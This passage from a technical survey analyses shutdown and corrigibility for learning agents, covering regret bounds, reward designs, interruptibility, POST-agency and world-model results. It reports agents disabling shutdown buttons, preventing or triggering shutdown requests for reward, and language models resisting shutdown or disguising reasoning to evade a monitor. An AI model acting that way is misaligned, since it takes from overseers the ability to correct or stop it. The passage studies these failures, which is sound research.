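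How the agent records an interruption also matters. If the operator unplugs the robot, the learning algorithm records that choosing "carry" earns nothing half the time. Q-learning then values carrying at 0.5, which gives the robot the same incentive to disable the button as it has under Sarsa. Hudson points out that Orseau and Armstrong's approach therefore requires a model of the world whose states include neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. This condition is hard to meet for an agent that models itself as a computer program.

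Ignoring interruptions has drawbacks. Langlois and Everitt note that an agent trained this way also fails to avoid damage to itself, since a broken arm changes its actions much as an interruption does. Orseau and Armstrong add that an agent that people switch off at the same time every night should prepare for it, which may need a completely different solution. Nayebi (*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, 2025) objects that such techniques remove some incentives to resist shutdown but don't ensure that the agent is honest or that any successors it builds will also accept shutdown.

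Safe interruptibility also does not limit resource gathering, and can even increase it. If an operator always stops the agent in the machine example after three steps, building earns 2 and working immediately earns 3, so an agent that took the interruption into account would not build. An agent that ignores the interruption expects to earn 16 by building, so it builds in every episode.

### Following mentors

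A designer can also compare the learner with human mentors who don't seek power, but a learner with low regret against them can still acquire more power than they do. The choice of mentors matters more if the guarantee compares the learner with the best of several mentors, as Ebtekar and Cohen's does.

Suppose nine mentors always start work immediately and a tenth always builds the second machine first. Under Hedge's bound with full feedback, a learner fails to build in at most 286 of 10,000 episodes on average, or 2.9%. The learner follows the tenth mentor because building earns more, and the other nine have almost no influence. Low regret requires acquisition unless every mentor refrains from it wherever it would earn more.

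An algorithm that learns only to imitate, like Plaut and colleagues', can provide the missing upper limit. An imitator that copied one of the ten mentors above, chosen at random in each episode, would build 10% of the time and earn 10.6 on average.

Approval is a less rigid way to use a mentor's judgement. In the most cautious version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer imagines taking over after the agent's next action and approves that action only if it would help the overseer finish the task. The agent can find better individual actions than the overseer would have thought of, but it gains nothing from starting a plan that the overseer could not complete. Farquhar and colleagues consider this version among the safest, but probably too restrictive. They generally prefer an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be if the agent itself carries on, because people can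 often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have devised or carried out.

This gives the agent more freedom to acquire resources, including resources the overseer would not know how to use. The overseer could go further and rely on a more capable predictor, such as a prediction market where people bet on the agent's reward. But in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden hints about nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was likely to succeed. An agent that was quietly gaining control of something valuable could win approval in the same way, if the traders noticed and the overseer did not.

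## How the reward function decides the outcome

An overseer's approval works by changing the agent's reward, which can reverse the conclusion even when the comparator class stays the same. In the ten-step machine example, working at once earns 10 and building a second machine first earns 16. If the designer subtracts 5 from the reward for building the second machine, building earns 11 and low regret still requires it. The two policies tie at a penalty of 6. At a penalty of 8, building earns 8, 2 less than working at once, so a learner with regret of at most 300 over 10,000 episodes builds in at most 150 of them on average.

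### Charging for resources

The right charge depends on details that the designer may not know, such as the length of the episode. Over an episode of H steps, the second machine adds H − 4, so a charge of 8 prevents building at ten steps but not at twenty. A charge may also reduce acquisition without ending it. When the agent could build several extra machines in ten steps, building two was best. With a charge below 2 per machine, two is still best. Between 2 and 6, one is best, and only above 6 is it best to build none.

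The agent may also have several ways to gain access to a machine. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 8 for building one, but the agent can rent one after two steps of paperwork. Renting earns 16, so a learner with the same regret bound must rent in all but 50 of the 10,000 episodes on average. If the designer then adds a penalty for renting, the agent might borrow a machine or get a neighbour to do half the work. A richer comparator class makes this problem worse because it is more likely to include a policy that uses a method the designer forgot to penalize.

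Penalising the result avoids some of this. If the agent loses 1 for every step in which a second machine works for it, building earns H − 2, which is 2 less than starting work immediately. But the designer has to define when a machine counts as working for the agent, and the penalty also stops the agent from building machines the owner would have wanted. A more general approach, attainable utility preservation, penalises actions that change how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals.

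### Four rewards for one shutdown decision

The obvious ways to reward an agent for accepting shutdown can backfire. In a variant of the twenty-step shutdown example with one machine, the operator asks the agent to shut down instead of switching it off. The request comes with probability 0.1, and only after step 5. The agent can accept or refuse. It can also give up one step of work early on to stop any request from arriving, or trigger the request itself and then accept it.

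| Reward | Accept | Refuse | Prevent | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work only | 18.5 | 20 | 19 | 5 |
| Work, −20 for refusing | 18.5 | 18 | 19 | 5 |
| Work, −20 for refusing, +20 for accepting | 20.5 | 18 | 19 | 25 |
| Work, −20 for refusing, +10 for accepting | 19.5 | 18 | 19 | 15 |

Low regret forces the agent to refuse shutdown requests in the first row, prevent them in the second, trigger them in the third and accept them in the fourth. Hudson illustrates the first three with a small grid world. An agent must cross a tile that may set off a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables these requests. By default, the agent goes straight to its target and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent makes a detour to the button. If the designer rewards acceptance, the agent goes back to set off more requests.

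Under the reward in the last row, preventing a request becomes the best policy again if the chance of a request exceeds 20%. When prevention takes one step of work, any bonus between 5 and 15 makes accepting best, but this range narrows as prevention takes less work. If prevention takes no work, no bonus makes accepting strictly best, and a bonus of exactly 15 makes accepting, preventing and triggering tie. Hudson accepts that a designer could penalise both refusal and the button in the grid world, but argues that this approach fails once the ways to block a request are too numerous to list, or the agent finds one that people missed.

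### Whether a single reward can be enough

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi argues that the difficulty is more fundamental. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi uses five conditions from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues: the agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from asking, doesn't cause its own shutdown, creates only agents that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its goal.

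The no-go proposition concerns environments with three features:

- an action OFF, after which the agent gets a reward of 0 forever;
- an action REWIRE, which permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward;
- some catastrophic states in which the agent's reward is nevertheless positive.

It states that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises its discounted sum meet all five conditions across all such environments.

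The proof has a step for each feature. OFF is worth 0, so the agent won't choose it if continuing is worth more. REWIRE is worth more than any honest work. If the highest ordinary reward is 1, the constant is 2.1 and γ = 0.9, REWIRE is worth about 21, while ordinary rewards add up to at most 10. Nayebi also adds a valuable state that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe, so the best policy goes through the catastrophe.

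Both steps of this argument have weaknesses. The first doesn't mention a request, and an agent that stays on when nobody has asked it to switch off is doing what the third condition requires. The proof also sets the value of OFF to zero, which excludes a bonus for accepting a request like the one in the table. The second step assumes that the agent values the altered rewards as much as the original ones, but an agent that judged REWIRE by its present reward function might see no gain in it.

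Nayebi's alternative has five components, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, honesty, caution and the ordinary task. The designer multiplies each by a weight and adds them up, with gaps between the weights large enough that the task can't outweigh the safety components. The sum is still a single number, so regret is as well defined as before. The setup differs from the no-go proposition's in that the sum rewards waiting for approval and the game has no action for rewriting rewards.

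In the one-round version, Nayebi's safety theorem uses the same reasoning as the earlier bound of regret divided by the gap. For example, weights of 12, 7, 6, 5 and 1, with a task worth between −1 and 1, meet Nayebi's conditions if the smallest nonzero caution penalty is 0.5. Waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, so at a weight of 12, switching to waiting gains 24. The agent can lose at most 12 on honesty, 5 on caution and 2 on the task, so waiting is better by at least 5. Low regret therefore supports deference in this case, because a learner whose regret averages 0.05 per round fails to wait in at most 1% of rounds.

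The multi-round theorem is much more limited. It requires each safety margin to exceed anything the agent could gain in later rounds, and Nayebi notes that larger weights alone can't achieve this when γ is 1/2 or more. The order of the weights makes the limit stricter. The margin for caution is smaller than the caution weight, while the four safety weights add up to more than four times that weight, so the condition fails whenever γ is 1/9 or more. In the carpentry workshop, expanding isn't worthwhile at any γ below 1/2, so the theorem applies only to agents that discount later rewards too heavily to expand.

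Deference doesn't guarantee good results either. In one of Nayebi's examples, an overseer approves everything, so a fully corrigible agent carries out a harmful action.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation tries to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown without listing the ways of doing so. It treats shutdown as one kind of change to the agent's goal. The designer first lets the agent refuse any such change at no cost, so it has no reason to pay for another way of preventing one. The designer then replaces the original reward with

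new reward = value of the action under the original goal if the agent refuses all changes + δ if it accepts them,

where "value" includes all expected future reward and δ is a positive bonus. The agent pursues this new reward myopically.

In the twenty-step example, suppose the agent decides at the start whether to prevent requests and whether to accept any that arrive. If it refuses all requests, its value is 20 without prevention and 19 with it. Under the new reward, these values stay the same if it refuses but rise to 20 + δ and 19 + δ if it accepts. The best choice is to allow requests and accept them.

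A learner with regret of at most 300 over 10,000 episodes then prevents requests in at most 300 episodes. It refuses requests in at most 300/δ episodes, which is 3,000 for δ = 0.1 and 100 for δ = 3. Hudson's theorem requires only that the bonus δ is positive, but a learner that is only close to optimal needs a larger bonus to keep refusals rare. A large δ gives the agent no incentive to trigger requests, because the agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives.

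Regret is well defined here, but we have to use external regret, which scores each decision in the situation the learner has actually reached. If we instead added up the new rewards over the agent's whole life and compared policies from the start, an agent that refused shutdown would collect rewards for longer, and the incentive to refuse would return. External regret doesn't discourage investment here, because the transformation includes an action's later effects in its immediate reward. Building the second machine is still worth 16, and working at once is worth 10. An agent with low external regret under this reward accepts shutdown and still acquires resources.

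Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible for any original goal that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. Until the first request, the agent earns as much under the original goal as it would have without the transformation, as long as its actions have the same effects whichever goal it has. The agent may still block a request if doing so doesn't reduce its reward, so Hudson recommends making any disruption of the shutdown channel reduce that reward at least slightly.

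In Hudson's grid-world experiments, standard training produced agents that resisted changes to their goals, and the reward transformation worked. When Hudson put the same idea into prompts for language models, they much less often disguised their written reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down by a monitor. The prompting result shows that models respond to such an instruction, but it doesn't test what they would learn from the transformed reward.

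### Preferences that no reward can represent

Another approach is to make the agent neutral about how long it runs. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and two have the same length if shutdown comes after the same number of steps. Thornley defines preference behaviourally, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

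An agent like this prefers a twenty-step life that earns 36 to one that earns 20, but has no preference between either of them and a five-step life that earns 5. No reward function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the five-step life the same value as both twenty-step lives, which differ in value from each other. Regret is therefore defined only between lives of the same length. When the lengths differ, there is no number for what the agent loses by choosing the shorter life.

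Thornley wants such incomplete preferences because complete ones make neutrality fragile. If the agent values a short life and a long life exactly equally, the slightest improvement to either breaks the tie, as with the bonus of exactly 15 when prevention is free. No improvement, however large, makes a POST-agent prefer a life of one length to a life of another.

Ordinary training can't be relied on to produce such agents, because an MDP always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, therefore hide part of the agent's history. The agent goes through a series of runs in worlds that look identical, without remembering earlier ones. In run i, its reward is

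λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (share of the coins available in a run of the chosen length that it collects),

where a is the number of earlier runs in which it chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is between 0 and 1. The more often the agent repeats a length, the less it earns. Any policy that maximises this reward chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible in each.

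Regret is defined in terms of this reward, but the conclusion depends on the comparator class. With two lengths and Cullen and colleagues' values of λ = 0.9 and 32 runs, an agent that collects every available coin earns the following totals.

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always the same length | 15.9 |
| Random length in every run | 32.7 |
| One length for 21 runs, then the other for 11 | 39.0 |

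The last policy is deterministic, but an agent must count its runs to follow it. Low regret against policies without memory makes the agent neutral. Against a richer class that includes counting policies, the neutral agent has a regret of at least 6.3 in every series, so its total regret grows in proportion to the number of series.

Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 small grid worlds with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms and tested them on 200 others. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths, which is at most 1 for two lengths. Agents trained with the two algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77; an agent that chose one length 79% of the time in every world would score 0.75. The trained agents collected 74% and 75% of the coins available in the lengths they chose, 11% and 18% better than agents trained on coins alone. A language model choosing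 among described courses of action scored 0.96 on neutrality and always chose the best option for its length.

In realistic settings, the agent can't be certain how long it will run. For this case, Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent compares options that have the same possible lengths by adding up the expected utility for each length, ignoring how likely each length is.

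Suppose that giving up one step of work in the twenty-step example reduces the chance of shutdown from 10% to 0.1%. Leaving the switch alone earns 5 if the operator uses it and 20 otherwise, which add up to a score of 25. Prevention earns 4 or 19, for a score of 23, even though its expected reward is higher (18.985 against 18.5). Each option now has a numerical score, so regret is defined again. A learner with regret of at most 300 by this score prevents shutdown in at most 150 of 10,000 episodes.

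Hudson objects that such an agent treats very small chances of surviving a shutdown command as certain. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that the operator will switch the agent off after three steps, and otherwise it will run for twenty. Building a second machine earns 2 if the agent is switched off early and 36 if it isn't, while working at once earns 3 or 20. The agent builds because it scores building at 2 + 36 = 38 and working at 3 + 20 = 23, even though the expected reward is 2.03 for building and 3.02 for working. Like a safely interruptible agent, it may acquire resources for a future it almost certainly won't have.

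### How much to ask of an agent

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* criticises POST-agency for reducing performance. In one of Cullen and colleagues' examples, an agent can collect a coin worth 2, or press a button that gives it more time and collect one worth 4. A neutral agent presses the button half the time and averages 3, so its ordinary regret grows by 1 per episode. If the second coin were worth 100, its regret would grow by 49. Under Neutrality+, the agent in the twenty-step example doesn't choose at random, but still loses 0.485 per episode by leaving the switch alone. By the ordinary standard, these agents don't satisfy premise 3, that the learner has low regret.

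Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much we need from the agent. In Thornley's earlier version of the shutdown problem, the agent must shut down whenever someone presses a button, never try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad thinks that arguments about existential risk require only that the agent accept shutdown, and not prevent requests for it, when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. An agent that insisted on finishing a maths problem could still meet this standard.

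Thorstad adds that a request is itself evidence that continuing could cause a loss. In the twenty-step example, the agent gains 15 by refusing. If it concludes from the request that continuing has more than a 15% chance of causing a loss of 100, accepting is best even without a bonus. For a loss of 15 million, a chance above one in a million is enough.

Low regret gives an agent reason to avoid a catastrophe only if its reward function counts the catastrophe as a loss. Nayebi's no-go proposition instead assumes that catastrophic states carry positive reward. Thorstad accepts that training may not produce agents that always do what we want, but he considers it a much stronger claim that they would care so little about people that they would cause a catastrophe even after an emphatic warning.

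He makes a similar objection to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it never met one in training.

Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Another team eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. So for most of these models, stating more clearly what people wanted was enough to reverse the behaviour.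 But the task involved no serious harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about the catastrophic cases that Thorstad has in mind.

### Low regret on many goals at once

Each learner so far has had one reward function. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that take a goal as input and must do well on many different goals. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal in this set, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best attainable. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy succeeds 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

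Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such agent contains a model of its environment. For a transition with true probability P, anyone who can question the agent can recover an estimate with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for 50 sub-goals and 0.03 for 500. The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues. For example, we could ask it to make an action succeed either at most r times in 50 attempts or more than r times. As r rises, the agent switches from the second alternative to the first, and we can estimate from the switching point how often the action succeeds. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this model to plan. It also doesn't extend to myopic agents, which can be optimal for goals about the next step without containing such a model.

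The same condition determines when the agent must acquire resources. Consider three goals in the ten-step machine example:

- Produce at least 12 units. This is impossible with one machine, so the agent must build.
- Produce 10 units without a second machine. Now it must not build.
- Be switched off by step 3. It must accept shutdown.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't choose at random, and every move here has a certain outcome, so the agent either always achieves a goal or never does. An agent with any δ below 1 must therefore show all three behaviours. An agent with a standing drive to acquire resources or stay switched on would fail at the second or third goal. To be competent across many goals, an agent must acquire resources when its current goal requires it and stop when it doesn't. Turner and Tadepalli call this kind of agent retargetable.

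Goals that don't mention shutdown can still make an agent resist it. Suppose the goal is to produce at least 18 units in the twenty-step example, and the agent can't refuse shutdown. It always succeeds if it gives up one step to prevent shutdown, and succeeds 90% of the time otherwise. It must therefore prevent shutdown only if δ is below 0.1. If the goal is instead to produce 18 units or be switched off, both policies always succeed, so the agent may follow either.

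The theorem assumes the agent can get from any state to any other, so it covers a shutdown only if someone can switch the agent back on. It also assumes the agent sees the whole state of its environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that have to work out from experience which environment they are in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember something that distinguishes them.

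For example, suppose that a notice at the start of each ten-step episode shows whether the second machine is free or carries a charge of 8, and then disappears. If an agent forgets the notice, it can best limit its worst-case regret by building the machine three quarters of the time, which gives a regret of 1.5 per episode in both cases. An agent with lower regret than this in both cases must have remembered the notice.

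All these conclusions require the agent to do well on each relevant goal, and real agents may not. Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer records could handle longer sequences of sub-goals, but they still failed completely at some goals, however long the records were, so they met no useful worst-case bound. Even so, the average error of the model recovered from their policies fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals they could handle.

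An accurate model of the environment is weak evidence about how an agent will respond to any particular goal. An average regret of 0.04 over 1,000 goals allows complete failure at 40 of them, and those 40 could include every goal that requires the agent to shut down.
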